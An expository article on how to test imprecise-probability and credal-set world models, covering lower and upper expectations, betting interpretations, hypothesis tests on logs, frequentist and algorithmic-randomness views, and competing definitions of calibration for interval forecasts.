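# How to test imprecise-probability and credal-set world models

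## Interval forecasts, credal sets and statistical tests

An imprecise probability is a range of probabilities, or a set of probability distributions, that a forecaster gives instead of a single number. Statisticians, engineers, economists and machine-learning researchers use such forecasts when the evidence does not support one exact figure, but the imprecision makes it harder to tell a good forecast from a bad one.

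Suppose an engineer forecasts that a backup generator will fail to start 3% of the time. We learn almost nothing about this forecast from one attempt, but we can test it with a few thousand. If the generator fails in about 3% of them, the forecast was good, and if it fails in 10%, the forecast was wrong. An interval forecast such as "between 2% and 5%" is harder to test. A failure rate of 3% is consistent with it, but also with "between 0% and 100%", which is uninformative. A rate of 6% lies outside the interval but could be due to bad luck. The engineer may also have meant that the probability varies within the interval from one attempt to the next, in which case there is no single true probability for the observed rate to converge to.

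Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, start from the same puzzle, using the example of a 20% to 30% chance of rain. They judged that the theory for evaluating precise forecasts was well developed, but that no comparable theory yet existed for sets of probabilities.

### Credal sets and expectations

A probability distribution assigns each possible outcome a non-negative number, and these numbers add up to 1. A credal set is a non-empty set of such distributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion. When there are only two outcomes, such as "starts" and "fails", a single interval can describe the set. For example, [0.02, 0.05] can represent every distribution that gives failure a probability in that range. With three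 or more outcomes, the ranges for the separate outcomes constrain one another and may not fully describe the set.

Quaeghebeur (2026), in *Imprecise probability foundations*, works through a case with three blood groups, A, B and O. Start from a distribution *p* that gives them probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Put two thirds of the weight on *p* and leave the last third completely open, so that the credal set is

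$$C = \left\{\tfrac{2}{3}\,p + \tfrac{1}{3}\,q \;:\; q \text{ any distribution on A, B, O}\right\}.$$

*C* is a triangle. At each corner, the open third goes entirely to one blood group. A gamble is a payoff that depends on the outcome and may be negative. The gamble in this example pays 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for O. The expected value of a gamble is the average of its payoffs, weighted by their probabilities.

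| Corner: open third goes to | A | B | O | Probability of "B or O" | Expected value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| B | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/6 | −1/6 |
| O | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 5/6 | −1/2 |

The lower expectation of a gamble is its smallest expected value over the credal set, and the upper expectation is its largest:

$$\underline{E}(f) = \min_{p \in C} E_p(f), \qquad \overline{E}(f) = \max_{p \in C} E_p(f).$$

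Checking the corners is enough, because an expected value is a weighted sum. It changes at a steady rate along any straight line through the triangle, so it reaches its extremes at the corners. Here the lower expectation is −1/2 and the upper is 1/6. The lower and upper probabilities of an event are the lower and upper expectations of a gamble that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. "B or O" has lower probability 1/2 and upper probability 5/6. The lower probability of an event is always 1 minus the upper probability of its opposite, so A has lower probability 1/6 and upper probability 1/2. By the same rule, a generator that fails with probability 0.02 to 0.05 starts with probability 0.95 to 0.98.

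The argument about corners also explains why most authors take credal sets to be closed (they contain their boundary) and convex (they contain every weighted average of two members). Adding all weighted averages of a set's members gives its convex hull, and Fröhlich and Williamson note that this never changes a lower or upper expectation. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) goes further and counts two sets with the same convex hull as the same forecast.

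Taking the convex hull is convenient, but it can lose independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example with two distributions. Events X and Y are independent under both, and each event has probability 1/3 under the first and 2/3 under the second. In the average of the two distributions, X and Y each have probability 1/2, so independence would require them to occur together with probability 1/4, but the actual probability is 5/18. The hull therefore contains a distribution in which X and Y are dependent, although they are independent in both of the original distributions.

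A credal set with a single member is an ordinary precise forecast. The opposite extreme is the vacuous forecast, which allows every distribution. Its lower expectation for a gamble is the worst payoff and its upper expectation is the best, so it gives the blood-group gamble the interval from −1 to 1. It gives any event that is neither certain nor impossible the interval from 0 to 1.

### Buying and selling prices

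Peter Walley's theory, the standard account of imprecise probability, reads these numbers as prices. As Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, explains it, the lower expectation is the highest price at which a person is willing to buy a gamble, and the upper expectation is the lowest price at which that person is willing to sell it. (Strictly, the theory commits the person only to prices a shade better than these limits.)

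In Miranda's example, a game-show contestant draws a ball from an urn and wins 10,000 euros for green, 5,000 for red and nothing for black. If the contestant knows only that there are no black balls, they can safely pay up to 5,000 euros for the draw, but no more, since every ball might be red. Once the ball is drawn but still hidden, the contestant can sell the unknown prize to a rival, and a cautious seller will want 10,000 euros, since every ball might be green. At 7,000 euros, the contestant is not committed to buying or selling.

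Consider a ticket that pays 1 if the generator fails to start. Anyone who bets by the forecast "0.02 to 0.05" buys this ticket at 0.02 and sells it at 0.05, and may decline to trade in between. With a precise forecast of 0.03, the buying and selling prices are both 0.03. *Imprecise probability trees* (2008) treats precise forecasts as one end of a scale and vacuous forecasts, where the two prices are as far apart as possible, as the other. Someone who bets by the vacuous forecast buys the ticket only at 0 and sells it only at 1, so they can never lose money on it.

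Prices can be faulty before any data come in. Miranda's contestant is offered a second prize on the same draw, worth nothing for green, 5,000 euros for red and 9,000 for black. Suppose the contestant pays 5,000 for the first prize and 5,500 for the second. Together they cost 10,500 euros and return 10,000 for green or red and 9,000 for black, so the contestant loses money whichever colour is drawn. Walley's requirement of coherence rules out such sets of prices, along with some subtler inconsistencies, and anyone can check it with pencil and paper. But coherence concerns only whether the prices are consistent with each other. A coherent forecast may still be badly wrong about the generator, and finding that out takes observations. Betting tests let a sceptic trade against the forecast at its own prices as observations arrive, and count the sceptic's growing wealth (which statisticians call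 an e-value) as evidence against the forecast.

### Why forecasters use sets

The simplest reason to use a set of probabilities instead of a single one is scarce data. Quaeghebeur compares two coins, one flipped twice and the other two million times, each landing heads exactly half the time. The usual estimate of the probability of heads is 1/2 for both, although it is nearly worthless for the first coin and solid for the second. A set can reflect this difference by being wide for the first coin and narrow for the second.

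Data can also be incomplete in a way that collecting more of the same kind would not fix. In another of Quaeghebeur's examples, a cheap test on eight people cannot distinguish blood group A from B. Five of the eight are "A or B", one is AB and two are O, so the share of A in the sample could be anything from 0 to 5/8. Treatment 1 works with probability 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1 for groups A, B, AB and O, so its average effectiveness in this sample lies between 0.425 (all five are A) and 0.4875 (all five are B). This interval requires no further assumption, whereas a single number would require a guess about how many of the five are A.

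Credal sets can also come from disagreement between sources. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) describes a common way to build one in machine learning, which is to train several predictors, give them the same input, and take their outputs together as the credal set. Singh and colleagues mention weather stations whose data suggest different chances of rain. Averaging the answers would lose the information that the sources disagreed.

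Uncertainty about behaviour to which nobody can assign a probability is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, though Chau and colleagues apply the term to any uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. In Daniel Ellsberg's classic example, an urn holds ninety marbles. Thirty are red and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown mix, so the probability of drawing red is 1/3, while the probability of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single distribution can justify both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. With a credal set, both choices make sense as a preference for known odds.

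According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, defenders of precise probability answer the argument from scarce data by saying that a precise forecaster can also tell the two coins apart. One more flip would move the estimate a great deal for the coin with two flips and hardly at all for the other. That seems right, but it gives no reason to prefer a bet on the well-tested coin. Interval width is also an imperfect measure of the amount of evidence, because two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other can leave a forecaster with plenty of evidence and a wide interval.

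### World models

Forecasts of this kind can be part of a world model, which is a mathematical description of how an environment responds to an agent's actions. In machine learning, a world model is usually a trained network. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes it as a system that turns the history so far into an internal state, from which it predicts what comes next. The paper also points out that two histories may be interchangeable for predicting reward yet differ in something that matters for choosing a safe action. For instance, a model that tracks only whether the lights stayed on could treat a generator with a full tank and one with a nearly empty tank as the same case.

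*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proving AI systems safe relative to a world model, and says that the model should handle Knightian uncertainty as well as ordinary uncertainty. A credal set is a natural way to do this. For each history and action, a credal world model gives a set of distributions over what happens next. The generator forecast is about the smallest possible example, with one action (call for power) and two outcomes.

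### Hypotheses, false alarms and power

In statistics, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions for the data, and it is true if one of those distributions generated the data. A precise forecast gives a hypothesis containing one distribution, and an imprecise forecast gives one containing many. A test is a rule, fixed in advance, that specifies which data will lead us to reject the hypothesis.

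A test can err by rejecting a true hypothesis or by failing to reject a false one. Its false-alarm rate is the largest probability of rejecting the hypothesis when it is true. Its power is the probability of rejecting the hypothesis when it is false in a specified way.

Suppose a supplier forecasts that 3% of its valves are defective. A buyer plans to inspect 100 valves and reject the forecast if 8 or more are defective. Assume that every valve has the same chance of being defective, independently of the rest. If the forecast is right, the buyer will find 8 or more defective valves with probability of about 0.01, which is the false-alarm rate. If the true figure is 10%, the probability is 0.79, which is the test's power against 10%. The power against 5% is only 0.13, so calling a test powerful means little without naming the error it is supposed to catch.

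Now suppose the supplier forecasts 2% to 5% instead. The false-alarm rate of the buyer's unchanged rule rises from 0.01 to 0.13, because it is the highest rate across all the values the forecast allows, and those now include 5%. To get it below 0.05, the buyer must raise the threshold to 10 bad valves. The false-alarm rate is then about 0.03, and the power against 10% drops to 0.55. Widening the forecast has therefore made it harder to refute. With the vacuous forecast, 0% to 100%, the false-alarm rate is 1 wherever the buyer puts the threshold, since the forecast allows a shipment in which every valve is bad.

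### The generator log

The generator offers a longer record. A model puts the probability that it fails to start between 0.02 and 0.05 at each demand, where a demand is any occasion, drill or real outage, that calls for it to start. The log shows 70 failures in 1,000 demands. (The figures are invented, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

The model gives a lower expectation of 20 failures in 1,000 demands and an upper expectation of 50. The log contains 70, a failure rate of 0.07. How strongly this counts against the model depends partly on what the interval was supposed to mean for the whole sequence of demands. It might mean that a single unknown probability between 0.02 and 0.05 governs all of them (the fixed reading), or that each demand has its own probability in that range, which may depend on everything that happened before (the varying reading).

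## What an imprecise model claims about the world

A credal set describes a single round, such as one attempt to start the generator. To test it against a log of 1,000 rounds, we need a hypothesis about the whole log. One credal set can yield several such hypotheses, which differ in how the distribution for one round relates to the distributions for the others.

### Three hypotheses from one credal set

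*Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2024) borrows an urn example from Dow and Werlang. Between 30% and 40% of the balls in an urn are black, and the rest are red. Someone might draw every ball from this urn, putting it back each time, or draw each ball from a new urn whose mix differs but stays within the same limits. In both cases, an observer who knows only the limits will give black a probability of 0.3 to 0.4 on every draw, but the two procedures can produce quite different records.

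Drawing from one urn corresponds to the fixed reading, where the rounds are independent and share one distribution *p* from the credal set *C*. Drawing from a row of urns corresponds to a varying reading, where the rounds are also independent but each round *i* has its own distribution *p*ᵢ in *C*, and the sequence *p*₁, *p*₂, … is settled before the first draw. Fröhlich and Williamson call this the non-stationary, locally precise model. "Locally precise" means that each round has an exact probability, and "non-stationary" means that this probability can change over time.

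In its full form, the varying reading also allows the distributions to depend on the past. Suppose the person who picks the next urn can look at the balls drawn so far. Then the only requirement is that, after every possible history, the distribution for the next round lies in *C*. *Imprecise probability trees* describes such processes by attaching a credal set to each point that a history can reach.

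Two draws are enough to separate the three hypotheses:

| Range of probabilities for | Fixed | Varying, independent rounds | Varying, may depend on the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| "black, then red" | 0.21 to 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.18 to 0.28 |
| "two different colours" | 0.42 to 0.48 | 0.42 to 0.48 | 0.39 to 0.52 |

If both balls come from one urn, the probability of "black, then red" is *p*(1 − *p*), which runs from 0.21 to 0.24. If they come from two urns, the first can be 40% black and the second 70% red, which gives 0.28. The probability of two different colours can be 0.52 only if the picker chooses the second urn based on the colour of the first ball. Suppose the first urn is 40% black. After a black ball the picker chooses an urn that is 70% red, and after a red ball one that is 40% black, so the probability is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.52.

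The hypotheses are nested:

$$H_{\text{fixed}} \subseteq H_{\text{independent}} \subseteq H_{\text{past-dependent}}.$$

One urn used repeatedly gives the same data as a row of identical urns, and a row set up in advance gives the same data as a picker who ignores the record. The three hypotheses are therefore nested, and each is strictly larger than the one inside it if *C* has more than one member. A test's false-alarm rate for the largest hypothesis is thus an upper bound on its rate for the other two. Data that refute the largest hypothesis also refute the smaller ones, but data that refute a smaller one may not refute a larger one.

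### Comparing the two halves of a record

Suppose a model gives an event a probability between 0.2 and 0.4 in each round. In a log of 1,000 rounds, the event happens 100 times in the first 500 rounds and 200 times in the next 500. The overall rate is 0.3, in the middle of the interval, so the total gives no reason to doubt the model.

If a single probability governed all 1,000 rounds, however, the two halves should have similar rates. They are 0.2 and 0.4. The usual way to judge such a difference is to divide it by its standard deviation, estimated here from the overall rate of 0.3:

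$$z = \frac{0.4 - 0.2}{\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{500} + \tfrac{1}{500}\right)}} \approx 6.9.$$

If the probability were constant, chance would produce a z-score this far from zero about five times in a trillion. Within the interval, the standard deviation is largest at 0.4, and even there the difference is about 6.5 standard deviations. This refutes the fixed reading. It also refutes any constant probability outside the interval, because the comparison tests only whether the probability stayed the same.

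The varying reading is unaffected, because if the probability was 0.2 for the first 500 rounds and 0.4 for the rest, the expected counts are exactly 100 and 200.

A different pattern can separate the two forms of the varying reading. Suppose the probability is 0.4 after a round with the event and 0.2 after a round without it. In a long log, the event will then occur in about 40% of the rounds that follow an event and about 20% of the rounds that follow a non-event, a gap of 0.2. Independent rounds can also produce a gap if the probability stays at 0.4 for some long stretches and 0.2 for others, because a round that follows an event is more likely to be in a 0.4 stretch. But as long as all the probabilities lie between 0.2 and 0.4, this gap cannot stay above about 0.05 as the log grows. A long log with a gap near 0.2 therefore refutes independent rounds but is consistent with the past-dependent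 form.

If we know only the total number of failures, the choice of reading may make no difference. The generator log showed 70 failures in 1,000 demands, against a forecast failure probability of 0.02 to 0.05 per demand. We can simulate each demand by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and recording a failure if the number falls below that demand's probability. Raising every probability to 0.05 can then add failures but never remove any, so 70 or more failures are most likely when every demand has probability 0.05. Even then, the chance is only about 0.0035. That bound holds for all three hypotheses, so the total counts equally against each. A log that also gave the order of the failures might count further against the fixed reading.

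### Frequencies that never settle

The observed frequency converges to the unknown probability on the fixed reading, but it need not converge on the varying reading. Suppose the record of 1,000 rounds is extended by continuing to switch between 0.2 and 0.4, with each new block as long as the whole record before it. The expected rate is then 0.2 after 500 rounds, 0.3 after 1,000, 0.25 after 2,000, 0.325 after 4,000 and 0.2625 after 8,000. In the long run, the frequency keeps moving back and forth between 4/15 (about 0.267) and 1/3.

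A number is a limit point of the running frequency if the frequency keeps coming back arbitrarily close to it as the record grows. Here every number from 4/15 to 1/3 is a limit point. Faster-growing blocks give wider swings. If each block is ten times as long as everything before it, the frequency swings between about 0.217 and 0.383. But no schedule of probabilities between 0.2 and 0.4 can produce a limit point below 0.2 or above 0.4.

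To see why, write *x*ᵢ for the outcome of round *i* (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) and *p*ᵢ for its probability given the past. The difference *x*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ has expected value 0 whatever came before, and by the strong law of large numbers the average of these differences tends to 0 with probability 1. The running frequency therefore follows the running average of the *p*ᵢ, and an average of numbers between 0.2 and 0.4 stays between 0.2 and 0.4. The same argument works for any gamble *f* with finitely many payoffs:

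$$\underline{E}(f) \;\le\; \liminf_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i) \;\le\; \limsup_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i) \;\le\; \overline{E}(f),$$

with probability 1 under every distribution that the varying reading allows. The two middle terms are the smallest and largest limit points of the average payoff. This is a law of large numbers for credal sets, and it becomes the ordinary law when the lower and upper expectations coincide. Peter Walley and Terrence Fine proved a version for finite records in 1982, for independent rounds. As Fröhlich and Williamson restate it, the lower probability that the frequency stays within any given margin of the interval approaches 1 as the record grows.

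Fröhlich and Williamson prove that, for independent rounds, the limit points of the frequencies form a closed, connected subset of the credal set's closed convex hull, and that any such subset is possible. For a single event, the frequency may therefore settle on any number in the interval or keep fluctuating over any part of it. The varying reading gives the event "the frequency converges" a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1, so neither convergence nor a failure to converge is evidence against that reading.

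A stable frequency does not establish the fixed reading either. If the probability alternates between 0.2 and 0.4 from one round to the next, the overall frequency settles at 0.3, but the frequency in the odd rounds settles at 0.2 and in the even rounds at 0.4. Fröhlich and Williamson call this hidden heterogeneity. It can be revealed by a selection rule, which picks out rounds by their position in the sequence. They also show that the frequency along any such rule has its limit points in the same convex hull, which gives the tester many more checks than the overall rate alone. If the event happened in 60% of several hundred rounds chosen in advance, that would be strong evidence against the varying reading, even if the overall rate were 0.3.

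### Can the world itself be imprecise?

On the fixed reading, a single probability exists and an interval expresses ignorance of it. Anyone who learned the probability would no longer need the interval. Fröhlich and Williamson note that researchers usually interpret credal sets this way, including those who train machine-learning systems to perform well under every distribution in a set. A smaller group of frequentists, who tie probability to long-run frequency, have tried to show that a credal set can describe the process itself.

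Walley and Fine began this programme with their 1982 paper. Their main model allows every sequence of distributions from the credal set, and they hoped the imprecision would show up as unstable frequencies. This was hard to express for a finite record because, however long the record, some permitted sequence of distributions varies so slowly that its frequency still looks stable. The lower probability of visible instability therefore tends to 0, although its upper probability tends to 1 if the credal set is wide enough.

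Kumar and Fine then proved in 1985 that the difficulty is general. A lower probability that comes from a set of distributions must give diverging frequencies a lower probability of 0 if it treats all times alike and satisfies a continuity condition, which is needed to connect finite records with what happens in the limit. In response, Fine and his co-authors gave up sets of distributions for some years and worked with lower probabilities that no distribution satisfies, which are incoherent by Walley's standard.

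Fierens and Fine (2001), in *Towards a Frequentist Interpretation of Sets of Measures*, returned to credal sets. They took the whole set as the description of the phenomenon and denied that any single member was the true one. They wanted to find long but finite records in which the frequencies keep oscillating in a pattern too complicated to explain simply.

In a trial, Fierens and Fine counted 5.5 million vowels in about 12,000 online job advertisements from December 2000. They grouped the vowels into three classes, cut the sequence into blocks of 250,000 and tracked the frequencies within each block. The ranges from the first nine blocks overlapped substantially with those from nine later blocks, but did not match them. They concluded that the data varied a good deal over time and that the estimated set would have to be wider to cover the later blocks. They had no test of whether a credal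 set fitted the data, and asked what the counterpart of a goodness-of-fit test would be. The vowels are weak evidence for an imprecise world, since a changing mix of employers and job types could plausibly produce the same drift.

By 2003 Fierens and Fine had changed their approach, partly because the overall frequency can vary over a narrower range than the probabilities that generate the outcomes. Fröhlich and Williamson give an example with two coins that land heads with probability 1/3 and 2/3. Someone flips them in blocks of increasing length, so the overall frequency of heads swings between 4/9 and 1/2. A forecaster who offers bets based on the interval from 4/9 to 1/2 can lose without limit to an opponent who knows which coin is being flipped. Fierens, Leandro Rêgo and Fine therefore studied frequencies along selected subsequences, in a model where the next distribution may depend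 on past outcomes.

In *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability*, Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023) interpret imprecise probability without assuming an underlying process. Strict frequentists define a probability as the limit of a frequency in an infinite sequence, so the probability is undefined when the limit does not exist. Fröhlich and colleagues use the set of limit points instead, and the upper expectation of a gamble is the largest limit point of its average payoff. They treat convergence as an assumption that may fail, because repeated trials never happen under truly identical conditions, only under conditions that match in the respects somebody judged relevant. This gives a credal set a meaning without reference to belief, but only for infinite sequences. Any finite record is consistent with both convergence and non-convergence.

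The obvious objection is that an exact probability that changes over time would explain the same data. Antonucci raised it in *Are there imprecise analogues of pseudo-random number generators?*, a 2018 message to a mailing list on imprecise probability, writing that "the imprecision is in the eye of the learner". Antonucci argued that a generator that jumps between distributions needs some way of selecting the jumps, and if that selection is random, its output is indistinguishable from that of a single averaged distribution.

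A standard probability model can fully describe some processes whose probabilities switch. If a fair coin decides in each round whether the probability is 0.2 or 0.4, the outcomes are independent with probability 0.3, and no test on the outcomes can detect the switching. If the probability instead stays fixed over long blocks, a constant 0.3 fails the test that compares the two halves of the data, but a precise model that includes the switching times still passes. Fierens and Fine recognized the objection that a standard model could account for the same data, and they appealed to Ockham's razor. They wrote that an imprecise model has a chance of acceptance only if every competing standard model is too complicated to take seriously. This condition is demanding, and a verdict in favor of the imprecise model could be overturned if a new idea about what drives the switching led to a simpler standard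 model.

Fröhlich and Williamson offer a less metaphysical answer, in which hidden heterogeneity depends on what the model records. Suppose the generator fails 5% of the time on cold mornings and 2% of the time otherwise. If the log omits temperature, the interval from 0.02 to 0.05 correctly describes the process as recorded. If the log includes temperature, two exact probabilities can replace the interval. This seems to me the most useful answer for testing, because it helps testers see where to look for a better model without having to decide whether the world is fundamentally imprecise.

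### Random for an interval but for no computable probability

Researchers in algorithmic randomness approach the dispute by starting with a single infinite sequence of outcomes, each 0 or 1, and asking which forecasts fit it. A forecast here is a rule that gives a probability or an interval for the next outcome after every possible history. A sequence is random for a forecast if no strategy that a computer could carry out lets a bettor make unlimited money on the sequence at the forecast's prices without ever borrowing.

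Every sequence is random for the vacuous forecast, because nobody can make money at its prices. The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … is not random for any other constant interval, because a program can predict it perfectly. If a sequence is random for a constant interval, the frequency of 1s stays within that interval in the long run, both in the whole sequence and in every infinite subsequence that a program can select.

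Gert de Cooman and Jasper De Bock used this framework to argue that randomness is inherently imprecise. *Computable Randomness is Inherently Imprecise* (2017) presented the first version of the argument, which considered only stationary forecasts, meaning those that stay the same in every round. The imprecision might therefore result from excluding forecasts that change. For example, a sequence that is random for a forecast alternating between 0.2 and 0.4 is also random for the constant interval from 0.2 to 0.4, but the interval is only a simpler and less informative description of the sequence.

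*Randomness is inherently imprecise* (2021) shows that for any interval from *p* to *q*, there is a sequence that is random for the interval but not for any computable forecast whose widest interval is narrower than *q* − *p*. So for some sequences that fit "0.2 to 0.4", no program that outputs exact probabilities fits, however it uses the history.

The word "computable" is essential. *On the (dis)similarities between stationary imprecise and non-stationary precise uncertainty models* (Persiau, De Bock and de Cooman, 2022) proves that without this requirement, every constant interval with *p* < *q* has a precise counterpart with exactly the same random sequences. The proof uses a sequence of switches, each 0 or 1, that is so irregular that no selection rule derived from the betting strategies can pick out infinitely many places where the switch always has the same value. For the interval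 [0.2, 0.4], the precise forecast is 0.2 wherever the switch is 0 and 0.4 wherever it is 1.

Any computable betting strategy permitted at the prices of this forecast could make bets that would be favourable to the sceptic at a price of 0.2 in only finitely many rounds. The forecast forbids favourable bets, so in each such round the price must be 0.4 and the switch must be 1. If there were infinitely many such rounds, the strategy would yield a rule for picking out infinitely many 1s, which the choice of switches excludes. The same reasoning applies to bets that would be favourable at 0.4. From some round onwards, therefore, every bet the strategy makes is unfavourable or fair at both prices, and the interval permits it too. Betting against the precise forecast thus gives the sceptic no lasting advantage over betting against the interval.

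Applied to the interval from 0 to 1, the theorem implies that there is a precise forecast, giving probability 0 or 1 in every round, for which every sequence is random. A forecast that is certain in every round and often wrong would normally fail a test. This one passes because the betting strategy never receives the forecasts as input, and no program can compute them.

*Imprecision in Martingale-Theoretic Prequential Randomness* (Persiau and de Cooman, 2023) uses a different definition, in which forecasts and outcomes arrive in turn and the betting strategy can respond to both. Suppose the outcomes come from a constant probability of 0.3, independently of how the forecast switches between 0.2 and 0.4. A sceptic can bet against the event when the forecast is 0.4 and on it when the forecast is 0.2, with an advantage in every round. If the forecast were instead the interval from 0.2 to 0.4,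 the sceptic would have no favourable bet. So although the two forecasts have the same random sequences under the earlier definition, announcing them round by round means that the same data can refute the switching forecast but not the interval.

Persiau and colleagues defend the restriction to computable forecasts on practical grounds. People learn forecasts from data with finite algorithms, which seem unable to find or even approximate the switching forecast. Learning the two ends of a constant interval seems far more feasible. If the competing forecasters are all computer programs, the restriction excludes none of them. But whether the world is imprecise remains open, because nature might follow an exact schedule that no program can calculate.

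## What it means for an interval or a set to be calibrated

A precise forecaster is calibrated if the announced probabilities agree with the observed frequencies. Grünwald and Halpern (2008), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, illustrate this with a television weather forecaster. It should rain on about 10% of the days on which she announces a 10% chance of rain. They call this a minimal requirement, because a forecaster who says 30% every day is calibrated if it rains on 30% of days, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

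With an interval, it is less obvious what should agree with what, and researchers have proposed several definitions of calibration. The following example distinguishes most of them. Every day, a model assigns a probability between 0.2 and 0.4 to a commuter train being late. The train is late on 10% of dry days and 50% of wet days, and dry and wet days are equally common. The interval is therefore too high on every dry day and too low on every wet day, but the model satisfies several of the definitions.

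### Counting events

The simplest definition compares totals. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, calls precise predictions calibrated for a set of events if they add up to the number of events that occur. For intervals, write *l*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ for the lower and upper probability in case *i*, and *y*ᵢ for the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not). The natural counterpart is

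$$\sum_{i} l_i \;\le\; \sum_{i} y_i \;\le\; \sum_{i} u_i.$$

Over 1,000 days, the train model allows between 200 and 400 late trains. If 500 days are dry and 500 are wet, we expect about 50 late trains on the dry days and 250 on the wet ones. The total of 300 is well within the allowed range, so the model passes.

Höltgen argues that the purpose of probabilities is to predict how many events will occur. Someone who loses the same amount at every event needs only the total count. If the stakes differ, the count must be right for each level of stakes. Suppose a forecast gives generators a 0.02 to 0.05 probability of failing on each demand, and there are 100 demands at hospitals, where a failure costs 100,000 euros, and 900 at offices, where it costs 1,000. There are 12 failures at hospitals and 18 at offices. The total of 30 is within the forecast range of 20 to 50, but the failures cost 1,218,000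 euros, while the forecast implied a cost of at most 545,000.

A stricter definition therefore applies the same inequalities within each group *G* of cases:

$$\sum_{i \in G} l_i \;\le\; \sum_{i \in G} y_i \;\le\; \sum_{i \in G} u_i \quad \text{for every group } G.$$

The inequalities for the groups add up to the inequality for the total, so a model that passes with fine groups also passes with coarser ones. But a model can pass with coarse groups and fail with finer ones, as the train model does. It allows at most 200 late trains in 500 wet days, when about 250 occur, and at least 100 in 500 dry days, when about 50 occur.

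The choice of groups matters a great deal. Cases are usually grouped by forecast, as with the weather forecaster. But the train model gives the same interval every day, so this method puts every day in one group and adds nothing to the check on the total.

Groups can also be too small. If a group contains only one day, the count is 0 or 1, and neither lies between 0.2 and 0.4, so even a perfect forecast would fail. To compare the definitions without this noise, the rest of this section replaces the counts with expected values. The average true probability in a group must then lie between the average lower and the average upper probability.

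### Calibrated combinations and valid sets

A different approach is to test whether the set contains a good precise forecast. *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) uses several predictors *f*⁽¹⁾, …, *f*⁽ᴹ⁾, each of which turns an input *x* into a distribution over *K* classes. The credal set for *x* contains all weighted averages of the predictors' outputs.

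They start from a strong definition for a single predictor. A predictor *f* is calibrated in distribution if, among all inputs for which it gives the same list of probabilities *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ), each class occurs as often as the list says:

$$P(Y = k \mid f(X) = s) = s_k \quad \text{for every class } k.$$

A set of predictors is then calibrated if at least one combination

$$f_\lambda(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \lambda_m(x)\, f^{(m)}(x)$$

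is calibrated in distribution, where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1 for each input. The weights may change from one input to the next. An earlier definition by Mortier and colleagues required the same weights everywhere, which made no allowance for one predictor being better calibrated in some regions and another elsewhere. When there are only two outcomes, a combination is simply a rule that picks one number from the interval for each input.

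We can write the train model as two predictors, one that always gives 0.2 and one that always gives 0.4. Weighting them equally gives a prediction of 0.3 every day. This combination is calibrated because the train is late on 30% of days, so the train model passes again.

Most people want a credal set to contain the truth. Jürgens and colleagues call a set of predictors valid if, for every input *x*, the true distribution of the outcome given *x* lies in the credal set for *x*. The train model fails this condition every day, since neither of the true probabilities, 0.1 and 0.5, lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

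As with the generator on cold mornings, whether the interval is valid depends on the model's inputs. If they contained nothing related to the weather, the probability of a late train given those inputs would be 0.3, and the same interval would be valid.

### Which definitions imply which

We can order four of these definitions by strength. Each implies all those below it, and the right-hand column gives a forecast that satisfies it but not the definition directly above. In the examples with two train lines, both lines run the same number of trains.

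| Definition, strongest first | Satisfies this one but not the one above |
|---|---|
| The set is valid | |
| The average is right within each announced interval | The commuter train |
| Some combination is calibrated | North line: forecast 0.2 to 0.4, late 60% of the time. South line: forecast 0.3 to 0.5, late 10% of the time |
| The total is right | Red line: forecast 0 to 0.1, always late. Blue line: forecast 0.9 to 1, never late |

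If a set is valid, the true probability lies in the interval for every input, so its average over the inputs with the same interval lies there too. These averages form a precise forecast with one number for each announced interval. Each number lies in its interval and equals the true frequency among the cases that receive it, so the forecast is a calibrated combination. The average of any calibrated combination equals the overall frequency and lies between the average lower and upper probabilities, so the total is right.

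On the north and south lines, a constant forecast of 0.35 lies in both intervals, and 35% of all trains are late. The constant is calibrated even though both announced intervals are badly wrong, because it pools cases that had separate forecasts. On the red and blue lines, no constant lies in both intervals, but the errors cancel in the total, and the overall rate of 0.5 falls within the 0.45 to 0.55 that the forecasts imply.

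Definitions based on other groups, such as wet and dry days, have no fixed place in this order. If there are finitely many inputs, making each one its own group gives validity.

### Fair insurance

The definitions so far compare probabilities with frequencies. Fröhlich and Williamson compare losses instead. They imagine a person who acts on the forecast and a forecaster who insures that person against the consequences.

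The person looks at the credal set *Q*(*x*) that the forecaster announces for input *x*, works out the upper expected loss of each available action, and takes the action for which it is smallest. Call the loss that follows *L*. The forecaster pays this loss and charges a premium equal to its upper expectation under the forecast. Let *C* be the credal set that describes how the data really arise. The forecast is calibrated for this decision if

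$$\overline{E}_C\!\left[\,L - \overline{E}_{Q(X)}(L)\,\right] = 0,$$

which means that the premium exactly covers the average loss under the least favourable distribution in *C*. It is sub-calibrated if the left-hand side is at most 0. The premium is then high enough under every distribution in *C*, and may be too high. Fröhlich and Williamson recommend this one-sided version for safety, where it is worse to underestimate a loss than to overestimate it.

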